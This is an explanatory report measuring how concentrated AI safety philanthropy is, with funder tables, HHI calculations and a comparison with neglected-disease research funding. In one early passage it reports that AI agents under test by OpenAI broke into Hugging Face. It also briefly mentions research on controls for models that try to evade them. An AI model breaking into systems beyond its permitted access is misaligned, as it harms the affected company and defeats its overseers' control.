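# How concentrated AI safety funding is compared with other fields that depend on philanthropy

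## The question and the measures it needs

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a system acts in ways its developers did not intend. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists some of the varied work that the organisation has funded over ten years. Examples include Cybench, a Stanford set of hacking tasks that testers give new models before release; Redwood Research, a nonprofit that designs controls intended to work even if a model tries to get round them; and MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers.

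AI companies and governments do some of this work themselves. The companies employ safety researchers, and Britain has a state AI Security Institute. But much of the rest has no paying customer. Epoch AI, for instance, publishes data on the computing power behind new models, and Coefficient Giving points out that there is often little commercial incentive to produce such data. In an interview covered by TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, also argued that government will not move as fast as philanthropy can, and said of the AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves." Berger is not neutral, since he runs the field's largest grantmaker, but a recent case supports his argument. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts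 AI models, and OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which is funded by donations and had received about $36.6m from Coefficient the previous November.

AI safety has few main funders. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest and recommends grants in AI safety and about a dozen other causes. Most of the money it directs comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away the money of Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit with an interest in the misuse of AI and in cooperation between AI systems. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors for urgent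 grants. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, funds academic research. The Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund mostly handle small grants. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a newcomer that plans to spend $1bn or more across all its causes in 2026, according to TNW.

Coefficient Giving supplies most of the philanthropic money in AI safety. It describes itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and gives this as a reason for other donors to come in. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, likens the position to a monopsony, a market with many sellers and a single buyer. A single donor paying 60% of the cost would be unremarkable for a village library but extraordinary for the world's cancer research. Judging whether AI safety funding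 is unusually concentrated therefore requires comparing it with other fields that depend on philanthropy, using measures that work the same way in each.

### Top share, HHI and effective number

The simplest measure is the **top share**, the percentage of a stated total that comes from the largest funder. A funder that gives more than half of the total is a dominant funder. The top share is easy to understand and check, but it doesn't show how the rest of the money is split among the other funders.

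Economists who study competition between firms more often use the **Herfindahl-Hirschman index**, or HHI, which is the sum of the squares of each funder's share, with shares written as fractions of the total. According to Macheel (2024), Albert Hirschman used the square root of this sum in 1945 to study trade patterns, and Orris Herfindahl arrived at the index independently in a 1950 dissertation on the American steel industry. The index runs from near 0, for a field with many small funders, to 1, for a field with only one. Competition authorities usually multiply it by 10,000. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of a market, which score 2,600, or 0.26 on the scale from 0 to 1.

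The HHI is easier to interpret as its reciprocal, one divided by the HHI. This is the **effective number of funders**, the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same index. The Department of Justice's four firms, with an HHI of 0.26, have an effective number of 3.8 rather than four because they are not quite equal in size. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration in the AI supply chain, credits this reading of the index to the economist Morris Adelman in 1969. Political scientists know the same calculation from Laakso and Taagepera (1979), who applied it to the party systems of western Europe in *“Effective” Number of Parties*. "Effective" here means "in effect" rather than "competent", as Trinity College Dublin's *Effective number of parties* explains.

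Now take an invented field in which four funders give $70m, $15m, $10m and $5m. The total is $100m and the top share is 70%. The HHI is

0.70² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.490 + 0.0225 + 0.010 + 0.0025 = 0.525,

and the effective number is 1 ÷ 0.525, or 1.9. Four funders exist, but the money is as concentrated as if there were slightly fewer than two equal ones. Nearly all of the index comes from the leader. The $70m funder is 14 times the size of the $5m funder and adds 196 times as much to the sum, because squaring favours the large.

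Fields with the same top share can have different HHIs, depending on how the other funders split the remaining money. The table compares the invented field with some others.

| Shares of the total | Top share | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 15%, 10%, 5% | 70% | 0.525 | 1.9 |
| 70%, 30% | 70% | 0.580 | 1.7 |
| 70%, and thirty funders at 1% | 70% | 0.493 | 2.0 |
| 50%, 50% | 50% | 0.500 | 2.0 |
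| 40%, 40%, 20% | 40% | 0.360 | 2.8 |
| 40%, and sixty funders at 1% | 40% | 0.166 | 6.0 |

The HHI adds a lot of information to the top share when the largest funder has 40%, as in the table, where one field's effective number of funders is more than double the other's. It adds rather little when the largest funder has 70%, because the index must then lie between 0.49 and 0.58 however the smaller funders divide the rest. In a field with a strongly dominant funder, the top share therefore already provides most of the information, and reporting the HHI to three decimal places makes the measurement seem more precise than it is.

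The effective number can also mislead on its own. Two equal funders give a value of 2.0, and one funder with 70% of the money alongside many tiny ones gives almost the same value. If a recipient falls out with a large funder, it can turn to another of equal size in the first field, but only to tiny ones in the second. Trinity College Dublin cites a similar demonstration for political parties, in which a system with three parties and one with 23 can both have an effective number of 3.00.

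*Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a book on how to measure diversity, places these measures in a single family, the Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to large shares. For the invented field, the Hill number that ignores the size of shares is the count of funders, 4. The reciprocal of the HHI is 1.9, and the Hill number based only on the largest share is the reciprocal of that share, 1.4. All three are correct, so someone could choose between them to make the field look diverse or captured. The book says scientists in general may choose, "consciously or not", the measure that suits their conclusion. It is safer to report both the top share and the HHI wherever the data allow.

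Lists of funders tend to name the big ones and lump the others together, but an HHI needs every share. Akimitsu's workable rule is to keep the unnamed remainder in the total but not square it. This treats the remainder as many tiny funders, so the result is a lower bound. If a source for the invented field named only the $70m funder, the rule would give 0.49, while the true figure is 0.525. Leaving the remainder out of the total would be worse, because it would inflate every named funder's share.

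### Whose money, whose decision, whose income

"Concentrated" can describe whose money it is, who decides where it goes, or how much of a recipient's income comes from one source. People who argue about AI safety funding switch between these meanings, which can give quite different numbers.

The **original donor** is the person or foundation whose money it was. The **grantmaker** is the organisation that chose where the money went. One grantmaker sometimes distributes money from several donors. In 2006 Warren Buffett pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation, so one organisation chose where money from two fortunes went. One donor's money can also go through several grantmakers. Coefficient Giving has handed about $1bn of its global health grantmaking to GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Lewars argues for that reason that GiveWell is more an extension of Coefficient than a counterweight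 to it.

The index depends on the unit counted. Suppose that the $70m in the invented field came from two donors, who gave $40m and $30m and left the decisions to one foundation. The HHI is still 0.525 when counted by grantmaker, but it falls to 0.285 when counted by donor, an effective number of 3.5. If one donor instead supplied the money for both the $70m and the $15m funder, counting by donor would give an HHI of 0.735 and an effective number of 1.4. The difference can be larger in real cases. Akimitsu finds that the production of leading AI models scores about 0.05 when the unit is the company and above 0.5 when it is the country.

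Each count reveals a different risk. If one grantmaker makes the decisions, its blind spots become the field's, however many donors fund it. If one donor supplies the money, a change of mind or a fall in that donor's fortune affects every grantmaker that donor funds. Lewars notes that in 2026 Buffett left the Gates Foundation out of his mid-year gifts for the first time. Even separate donors may not be independent. TNW observes that the next large sums for AI safety will probably come from people who hold shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, and those shares could well fall together.

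A recipient's dependence on one source is a separate measure. Lewars, who runs an advisory business for donors and discloses that interest, says the real test of over-concentration is whether anyone else could become the majority funder if the main one withdrew. He describes strategy meetings at which charities asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, so a dollar from another donor can allow them to accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures.

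Lewars may well be right about what matters most to a particular charity, but a field's HHI cannot measure it. If four equal funders each pay the whole budget of a separate set of recipients, the HHI is only 0.25, yet every recipient depends entirely on one funder. Measuring that dependence would require each recipient's accounts, which few fields publish in usable form. This report therefore compares AI safety with other fields at the level of whole fields, by whose money it is and who decides where it goes.

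### What counts as the total

Two totals are useful denominators for calculating funding shares. The **philanthropic total** is all the money that foundations and private donors give to a field. The **whole-field total** is all the money that anyone, including governments and companies, spends on the field's work.

Adding a government that spends $100m and a company that spends $50m to the invented field raises the whole-field total to $250m. The dominant foundation still gives $70m, but its share falls from 70% of the philanthropic total to 28% of the whole-field total, which puts it second to the government. The HHI drops from 0.525 to 0.284. Macheel describes the same problem in competition law, where the parties to a case may dispute whether Apple competes with all makers of mobile phones or only with makers of the better smartphones, because a wider market tends to make every company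 in it look smaller.

The right total depends on which funding an organisation can get and would accept. A university group that can apply for state research grants should consider funding for the whole field. The philanthropic total is more relevant to an organisation that criticises governments and AI companies and would not want their money. In either case, a philanthropic share in one field can't be fairly compared with a whole-field share in another.

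### Why begin with neglected diseases

Neglected diseases mainly afflict people in poor countries, so drug companies can expect little profit from treating them, and research depends heavily on governments and foundations. This field is the natural first comparison because the G-FINDER survey has carefully tracked global spending on new products against these diseases every year since 2007, according to *Neglected Disease Research and Development* (2024) by Policy Cures Research, now called Impact Global Health. The survey has a fixed scope, the research and development of products to prevent, diagnose, control or cure the diseases. It reports public, philanthropic and private funders separately, which gives totals for philanthropy alone and for all funders. It also follows money that reaches researchers through intermediaries, so that funding can be traced to the original donor (Policy Cures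 Research, 2023).

Neglected-disease R&D is also a useful comparison because one foundation, the Gates Foundation, dominates its philanthropic funding, much as Coefficient Giving does in AI safety. However, most of the field's money comes from governments. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) put total funding at $4.17bn for 2023, with governments supplying 63%, a record low by its count. Foundations and companies together therefore account for at most 37%, so no foundation can dominate the field as a whole. Dependence on a few donors is a familiar worry there too, as in Edwards's (2017) article on that year's G-FINDER report, *R&D for neglected diseases reliant on just two donors, G-FINDER report warns*.

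Participation in the survey changes slightly from year to year, which affects its totals. Recorded spending fell by $29m in 2023, or by $70m after Impact Global Health adjusted for a slight rise in the number of participants. The survey reports company spending only as an anonymous total, so an HHI for the whole field can only be a lower bound, like Akimitsu's. The survey also depends on concentrated philanthropy itself. The Gates Foundation pays for it, and Impact Global Health (2025) also acknowledges core funding from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. AI safety has no equivalent survey, so estimates of its funding have to draw on grant databases, funders' announcements and some guesswork.

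## How concentrated AI safety funding is

The best available table of AI safety funders is in the 1 November 2026 edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. It lists each funder's donations in 2025 and expected donations for 2026. Manifund, one of the smaller funders in the table, calls the numbers rough and says that many are best guesses from public information.

Some of the funders are little known. The Astralis Foundation, a British nonprofit with a Swedish sister foundation, pools money from more than a dozen donors. At Lightcone Commons, a panel of evaluators advises several donors at once. BlueDot Impact runs training courses and began making grants at scale in 2026. The GTR AI Safety Fund gives away money from Jan Beckers, a German technology investor. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in August 2026, so the two share a row.

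| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 72.2% | $1,000M | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 10.6% | $200M | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | 5.3% | $100M | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | $100M | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | 6.2% | $64M | 3.5% |
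| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0% | $45M | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | $15M | 2.6% | $40M | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 1.8% | $20M | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | 0% | $11M | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | – | $10M | 0.5% |
| Manifund | $6M | 1.1% | $8M | 0.4% |
| LTFF / Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | 0.2% | $4M | 0.2% |
| Total | $566.2M | | $1,852M | |

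The amounts leave out what governments and AI companies spend on safety, so these are shares of the philanthropic total, counted by grantmaker.

### The measures for 2025

Coefficient, the largest funder, gave $409M of the $566.2M in AI safety funding in 2025, or 72%. Longview came next with $60M, about a seventh as much. The HHI is the sum of the squares of each funder's dollar amount, divided by the square of the total.

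(409² + 60² + 35² + 30² + 15² + 10² + 6² + 1.2²) ÷ 566.2² = 173,368 ÷ 320,582 = 0.541

The effective number of funders is 1 ÷ 0.541, or 1.8. Coefficient alone accounts for 96% of the index.

An organisation that Coefficient has turned down still has a fair choice of funders, but together they give much less. The seven other funders with a figure for 2025 gave $157.2M between them, less than two-fifths of what Coefficient gave. Among those seven, the HHI is only 0.25, an effective number of 4.1 funders.

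### How firm the 2025 figures are

Coefficient's row matters most, and its total could be too high or too low. Manifund added up the published 2025 grants of two Coefficient funds: $324.3M from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0M from the GCR Opportunities Fund. GCR stands for global catastrophic risks, which include engineered pandemics as well as AI, so some of the $85.0M probably went to other fields. Excluding that fund would lower the top share to 67% and the HHI to 0.48.

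On the other hand, Coefficient doesn't publish every grant. In July 2026 it announced $160M for Resolution, a new AI alignment research organisation, and the grant was still missing from its public database on 1 November. In the September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving put its 2025 commitments at $351M across technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). That is more than the database shows for the entire Navigating Transformative AI Fund, even though the post's description of the $351M doesn't mention AI policy. Using $351M instead of $409M, the top share is 69%.

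The other rows vary in quality. The LTFF's $1.2M is solid, since two separate records agree on 20 grants. Longview's $60M comes from a staff member's post. According to its appeal, *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, Longview sends the reports on its private funds to donors and does not publish them, so outsiders can't itemise the $60M or see whether some of it also appears in another row.

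AISTOF's $15M figure is even less certain. It comes from Trace, Manifund's database of grants, which itemises only 9% of the fund's giving and estimates the rest. Manifund describes such totals as best guesses for funders that don't report, and it mostly uses AI to label grants by cause.

The table also counts $1.75M twice, in the rows for AISTOF and Manifund, because AISTOF made that amount of its 2025 grants through Manifund. Counting it once raises Coefficient's share by only 0.2 percentage points. Coefficient's three-year, $25.6M grant to BlueDot in 2025 doesn't cause the same problem for that year because BlueDot had barely begun to make grants.

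Missing funders are a bigger problem. Manifund's table leaves out the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and made $7.08M of grants in 2025. Astralis has no figure for 2025, although it deployed more than $30M in its first 18 months. If Astralis had deployed all of that money in 2025, adding both funders would lower Coefficient's share to 68%.

Many small donors also fund AI safety. Trace covered over 700 funders when Manifund launched it in August 2026, according to *Announcing Trace*, and more than 800 by November. But Coefficient's share would fall to half only if the table were missing about $252M, more than four times Longview's giving. Small grants are unlikely to add up to that much, though a few very large private gifts could.

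### Lower and higher totals

Other estimates of the field's size differ widely, and some would make Coefficient Giving's share much smaller. The largest comes from Coefficient itself, which estimated in passing in October 2025 that philanthropy to limit climate change, at about $9–15bn in 2023, was about 20 times AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That would put AI safety philanthropy at $450M to $750M. Coefficient later counted its own 2024 commitments as $168M, which would be 22% to 37% of that total.

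On those figures, Coefficient gave well under half of the total in 2024, so it was not a dominant funder. Yet the same article describes Coefficient and Good Ventures as a concentrated share of the field's philanthropy. Both descriptions can be true if a quarter or a third counts as concentrated, but they give different impressions.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post by Stephen McAleese updated in January 2025, reports far smaller sums. For 2023, it lists about $46M from Coefficient (then called Open Philanthropy), about $30M from the SFF and about $4.3M from the LTFF. Coefficient's share of this $80.3M total is 57%, and the HHI is 0.47.

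The total implied by Coefficient for 2024 is about six to nine times McAleese's total for 2023. Normal growth can't explain the difference, because McAleese found that funding had risen by an average of only about $13M a year. McAleese's definition probably explains much of it, since it includes work to reduce the risks of advanced AI, especially risks to human survival, but excludes work on privacy, fairness, disinformation and jobs. The count also covers mainly the big funds and leaves out smaller funds, individual donations and academic grants, so McAleese calls it probably conservative.

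Coefficient's own accounts show how much the boundary matters. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its technical AI safety team gave $46M in 2024, while the $168M for the same year also includes security and fieldbuilding. The narrower figure is barely a quarter of the wider one. (It happens to equal McAleese's figure for 2023, but it covers a different year and a single team.)

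Figures for a single year can also mislead. Open Philanthropy often made large multi-year grants, such as $11M over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, in 2021. If the database records such a grant in full in its first year, Open Philanthropy's share rises that year and falls afterwards. McAleese estimates that, over the lifetime of the three funds, Open Philanthropy spent about $336M on AI safety, the SFF $53M and the LTFF $10M. Open Philanthropy's share of that total is 84%, compared with 57% for 2023 alone.

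Adding up the funders whose giving is known produces a rough total for 2024. Coefficient committed $168M, and Manifund reports $41M for the SFF and $5–6M a year for the LTFF up to 2024. Longview gave $60M in 2025, more than double its 2024 figure, so it gave at most about $30M in 2024. These four add up to about $245M, of which Coefficient accounts for 69%. Macroscopic, AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences gave a combined $55M in 2025, and if they gave the same in 2024, the total would be about $300M.

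That still leaves $150M to $450M of Coefficient's implied total without a named funder. The article gives no breakdown. The total may reflect a broader definition, private gifts, or rounding in a loose comparison between two different years. If the unexplained money existed and continued at the same level in 2025, Coefficient's share that year would fall from 72% to between 40% and 57%.

| Year and estimate | Total | Coefficient's share | HHI | Effective number |
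|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, McAleese's three main funds | $80M | 57% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 2024, four funders with known giving | $245M | 69% | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 2024, total implied by Coefficient | $450–750M | 22–37% | – | – |
| 2025, Manifund's table | $566M | 72% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 2025, without the GCR Opportunities Fund | $481M | 67% | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| 2025, with Astralis and Future of Life Institute | $603M | 68% | 0.48 | 2.1 |
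| 2025, with the unexplained money from 2024 | $716–1,016M | 40–57% | – | – |

Coefficient's share is above half in every estimate that names its funders. It is clearly below half only when calculated from the implied total, which depends on a rounded ratio. Manifund's 72% is therefore a reasonable central figure for 2025, with about 67% as the low end if Manifund's list of large funders is nearly complete. Both figures remain uncertain because the implied total gives a lower share.

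### Counting by original donor

Coefficient's share overstates how much of the money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. Coefficient Giving directed over $1bn across all its causes in 2025, including more than $200M from donors other than their foundation, Good Ventures. That outside money was over twice the previous year's amount. The letter reporting these figures doesn't give the portion of the $200M that went to AI safety. If outside donors supplied about a fifth of Coefficient's $409M in AI safety funding, as they did across its causes, then Good Ventures supplied about $327M, or 58% of the field's philanthropic total. If all $200M went to AI safety, which is the extreme case, Good Ventures' share would be about 37%.

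The couple's money also reaches the field through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows that Jaan Tallinn was the only donor in the fund's 2025 round. Moskovitz joined him in 2026, and Manifund reports that Moskovitz is funding $29.03M (46%) of the $63.13M main round and Tallinn the other $34.10M. The SFF's own evaluators still recommend the grants, so a charity that Coefficient has rejected can get a second opinion there. But the SFF offers that charity less protection if Moskovitz loses interest in the field, because much of its money is now his too.

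Lightcone Commons draws on the same two donors. Its tentative list at launch included $10m from Tallinn, on condition that others matched it, and about $5m from Moskovitz for the first round. If Good Ventures supplies all of Coefficient's $1bn, counting Moskovitz's contributions to both schemes with Coefficient's money would raise the expected top share for 2026 from 54% to 56%. The increase is small, but the smaller funders are less independent of Coefficient's main donor than their names suggest.

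### What might change in 2026

Manifund expects AI safety philanthropy to more than triple in 2026, to $1,852M. Coefficient's giving would grow about 2.4 times and everyone else's about 5.4 times, so Coefficient's share would fall to 54%. The HHI would fall to 0.33 and the effective number of funders would rise to 3.0. Coefficient would still narrowly qualify as a dominant funder.

These are forecasts, and some are already well out of date. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* listed the SFF as planning to give $20–40M, but its main round alone came to $63M. The *Bulletin* also put Lightcone Commons' first round at about $20M, and by November the expected figure was $45M. In March, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because grantmakers might spend their time setting up new organisations.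 By September, Coefficient said it was on track to commit over $1bn to AI safety, with $352M committed in August alone.

In the forecast, the figures for the OpenAI Foundation and Longview, the two largest funders after Coefficient, have the weakest evidence. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130M of grants in what it calls AI resilience, a programme that also covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. It had not published a list of these grants by 1 November. Manifund's $250M figure for the foundation is an estimate based on that announcement and on the foundation's plan to spend over $1bn across all its programmes.

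The July edition estimated Longview's 2026 giving at about $350M by doubling the increase in the running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89M at the end of 2025 to $266M in June. The November edition instead uses $200M, a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. Neither figure is a record of grants paid. The website total rose by $177M in six months, so $200M could prove too low, unless the increase included earlier giving that was added late.

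Whether Coefficient remains dominant depends on the choice between them. With $350M for Longview and everything else unchanged, Coefficient's share falls to just under 50% and the HHI to 0.30. If instead the OpenAI Foundation gives only the $130M it mentioned in June and Longview repeats its $60M from 2025, Coefficient's share is 63% and the HHI is 0.41. Macroscopic's figure could also overstate its AI safety funding, because its "up to $100m" covers all its interests, including animal welfare.

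Grants already made public are more concentrated than the forecast. Coefficient's database lists $286.9M for 2026 across the two funds. Three grants that it has announced but not listed there (Resolution, more than $70M for Redwood Research and $10M for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety) bring the total to about $527M. The SFF has published $63M of recommendations, BlueDot has given about $9M and Manifund about $7M. Coefficient's lead is partly due to other funders being slower to publish. The OpenAI Foundation has not published its AI resilience grants, Lightcone Commons has not published its results, and Schmidt Sciences has not named winners from its three AI safety calls of 2026.

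Money promised in one year can be spent over several. Redwood's grant covers two years, and Coefficient has recommended another $68M for Epoch AI over three. If the payments are spread evenly, the two organisations would receive about $58M of that $138M in the first year. If Coefficient makes many long grants in 2026, its share of the year's commitments would therefore be larger than its share of the money its recipients spend that year, unless other funders make equally long commitments.

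Money from outside the established group of funders is still scarce. The July edition observed that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's rising prominence had not yet brought in many new donors. The November edition adds Astralis and the GTR fund, but their expected $110M is only 6% of the 2026 total.

Coefficient Giving is preparing for a possible wave of new donors, though it says the amount and timing are unclear. These donors might not add many grantmakers. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the founders of a public database of funding opportunities expect established funders such as Coefficient, Longview and the SFF to absorb much of the new money. If new donors placed an extra $200M through Coefficient in 2026, and Good Ventures supplied the original $1bn, the largest grantmaker's share would rise from 54% to 58%, while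 the largest donor's share would fall from 54% to 49%.

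## Neglected-disease research, the best-measured comparison

Unlike AI safety, neglected-disease research has a regular funding survey, called G-FINDER. The George Institute for International Health published the first results in February 2009. According to the Gates Foundation (2009), they showed that funders spent over $2.5bn on research into new products in 2007, with almost 80% going to HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

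G-FINDER results come out slowly. The figures for 2023 appeared in January 2025, and Policy Cures Research (2021) warned that the pandemic had lengthened the usual delay for the 2019 figures. G-FINDER is therefore of little use for judging what funders are doing this year, but its figures for past years are much more reliable than any available for AI safety.

### What G-FINDER counts

To be included, a disease must disproportionately affect people in low- and middle-income countries, require new products because none exist or the existing ones aren't good enough, and have a market too small to attract research by private companies.

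The survey team applies the same criteria to each type of product, with help from an advisory committee of outside experts. For leptospirosis, a bacterial infection, the team counts only research on diagnostic tests. Scabies was added to the list of diseases in 2020 and yaws, a bacterial disease of the skin and bones, in 2022. Giardiasis, a gut infection, was removed in 2022 after several years without any recorded research.

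The market test affects how concentrated the field looks because it excludes research that companies would pay for anyway, so governments and foundations inevitably fund most of the rest.

For the listed diseases, G-FINDER covers work from basic research through to studies of products already on the market. It leaves out research on health systems, and social or epidemiological research that isn't tied to a new product. It also leaves out the delivery of treatments, advocacy, routine disease surveillance, community education and general training. A foundation's spending on a trial of a new malaria drug would therefore count in full, but its spending on malaria drugs for patients would not count at all.

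Much of the money passes through product development partnerships (PDPs), nonprofits that develop drugs, vaccines and tests for diseases that companies neglect. Three of them are based in Geneva, including the Medicines for Malaria Venture, and none of the three has a laboratory, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss non-profit drugmakers team up as funding shrinks*. They rely on drug companies for collections of molecules and for manufacturing. If a foundation gives $10M to a partnership, which then pays it to a university, G-FINDER counts only the foundation's grant. This avoids the kind of double counting in Manifund's table.

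G-FINDER counts foundation funding by grantmaker, not by the donor whose money the grantmaker spends. For example, its tables list Open Philanthropy under its own name rather than under Good Ventures.

### Prices, missing answers and pooled companies

The survey team converts local currencies at the average exchange rate for the year and adjusts earlier years for inflation. Funding fell by 10% in 2022 after the inflation adjustment, but would have fallen by only 3% without it. Policy Cures Research admits that the adjustment may have been too strong, because it used 8.0% for American inflation, while the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) estimated that its own costs rose by 4.9%.

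Inflation hardly affects a funder's share of a single year's total, since all the figures are in the same year's dollars. Exchange rates matter more. If the pound falls against the dollar, the British foundation Wellcome appears to give a smaller share even if it gives the same number of pounds.

Missing data can also distort the figures. The Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR) and another Indian state funder gave nearly $64M in 2020 but supplied no data for 2021. Total recorded funding fell by $44M that year. Policy Cures Research's "participation-adjusted" total, which includes only organisations with data for both years, fell by less than $10M. The missing data distorted the figures much more for diseases that receive little funding. The two Indian funders had provided 98% of the money for leptospirosis in 2020, so without their data its recorded funding dropped to about $30,000.

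The adjustment can even reverse a trend. In 2023, spending on neglected diseases fell by nearly half among small drug companies that had also taken part the year before. Without the adjustment, small companies' spending appeared to rise by 22% because new participants were included.

The survey reports company funding anonymously to protect commercial secrets, but it splits the total between large multinationals ($541M in 2023) and smaller firms ($78M).

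Our World in Data's *Funding for technology* (2026) reports that the Gates Foundation has paid for the survey since it began. The foundation is also the largest philanthropic funder the survey covers. This is an obvious conflict of interest, but there is little sign that it has made the publisher, Impact Global Health, reluctant to criticize the foundation. In the edition covering 2023, Impact Global Health questioned the foundation's biggest current bet, a $500M trial of a tuberculosis vaccine called M72. It estimated a roughly 30% chance that M72 would prove less effective than the existing BCG vaccine, and argued that the trial would not be worth the cost unless the vaccine made tuberculosis less common.

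A more likely source of error is that small funders are easier to miss. According to Our World in Data, large funders usually respond, and the survey team prioritizes following up with those that don't. The big funders' shares are therefore probably a little too high. Even so, the Gates Foundation's share would fall to half only if the survey had missed another $621M of philanthropic money in 2023.

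### Who paid in 2023

Governments provided $2,622M of the $4,170M spent on neglected-disease research in 2023, foundations and other private donors provided $929M, and companies provided $619M. The table shows the NIH, which was the largest funder overall, and the main philanthropic funders.

| Funder | 2023 | Share of philanthropic total | Share of whole-field total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Institutes of Health | $1,827M | – | 43.8% |
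| Other public funders | $795M | – | 19.1% |
| Gates Foundation | $775M | 83.4% | 18.6% |
| All companies combined | $619M | – | 14.8% |
| Wellcome | about $109M | 11.7% | 2.6% |
| Fundació La Caixa (Spain) | about $13M | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Open Philanthropy | about $3M | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Other philanthropic funders | about $29M | 3.1% | 0.7% |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the funding changes that Impact Global Health describes. Wellcome's funding fell by $4.9M, or 4.3%, which implies about $114M in 2022 and $109M in 2023. Because the percentage is rounded, the 2023 figure could be anywhere from $107M to $112M. The same method gives 2023 figures of about $13M for La Caixa, whose funding rose by $8M, or 145%, and about $3M for Open Philanthropy, whose funding fell by $4.7M, or 63%.

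The Gates Foundation is clearly dominant within philanthropy. It gave about seven times as much as Wellcome, and these two foundations together gave 95% of the philanthropic total. Everyone else gave about $45M. The philanthropic HHI is

(775² + 109² + 13² + 3²) ÷ 929² = 612,684 ÷ 863,041 = 0.71,

which is an effective number of 1.4 funders. The remaining $29M makes no difference to the second decimal place, however it is divided. The Gates Foundation alone accounts for 98% of the index.

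Across the whole field, the Gates Foundation is only the second-largest funder, and no organisation is dominant. The HHI depends on how the $619M from anonymous companies was divided among them. It would be about 0.23 if the money came from many tiny companies, because their shares would add almost nothing to the sum of squares, and 0.25 if it all came from one company. The effective number of funders is therefore between 4.0 and 4.4.

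Whether US agencies are counted separately or together affects the HHI more than how the anonymous companies are counted. The agencies, which include the NIH, the Department of Defense and USAID, gave $1,968M in 2023, or 47% of the total. Treating them as a single funder raises the HHI to between 0.26 and 0.28. The combined figure is better for judging the risk of a change in US policy, while counting agencies separately is better for showing scientists how many places they can apply to.

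The US government and the Gates Foundation together provided 66% of the field's total funding. That share has barely changed in years. In 2017 Nick Chapman, a researcher at Policy Cures Research, told Devex that two donors had provided two-thirds of all funding for the previous ten years. The NIH and the Gates Foundation together gave only about 58% in 2016, so his figure makes sense only if he counted the whole US government as one donor.

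Some recipients depend on the Gates Foundation much more than its 19% share of the field's total funding suggests. In 2023 it provided almost half of the funding for product development partnerships, over $100M more than the next largest funder, Britain's foreign ministry. Even so, the foundation's funding for these partnerships was nearly three-quarters below its 2008 peak. Over half of all philanthropic money in the field now goes to universities and other research institutes instead.

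### How the Gates Foundation's share has changed

The Gates Foundation has been the largest philanthropic funder in every year of the survey. The table shows the shares since 2013, calculated from totals in the editions covering 2022 and 2023. The HHI is a lower bound because the editions don't name every funder, but the true value is only very slightly higher.

| Year | Philanthropic total | Gates Foundation | Wellcome | HHI |
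|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $821M | 79% | 15% | 0.65 |
| 2014 | $776M | 83% | 15% | 0.71 |
| 2015 | $775M | 84% | 12% | 0.72 |
| 2016 | $819M | 83% | 14% | 0.70 |
| 2017 | $818M | 77% | 14% | 0.61 |
| 2018 | $853M | 78% | 15% | 0.63 |
| 2019 | $877M | 80% | 14% | 0.65 |
| 2020 | $883M | 76% | 16% | 0.61 |
| 2021 | $838M | 79% | 15% | 0.65 |
| 2022 | $767M | 81% | 14% | 0.68 |
| 2023 | $929M | 83% | 12% | 0.71 |

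The totals up to 2022 are in 2022 dollars, and the 2023 total is in 2023 dollars.

The share stayed between 76% and 84% throughout the period. It was lowest in 2020, when Wellcome's and Open Philanthropy's contributions both peaked, at $137M and $28M. Even then, the effective number of funders was only 1.6.

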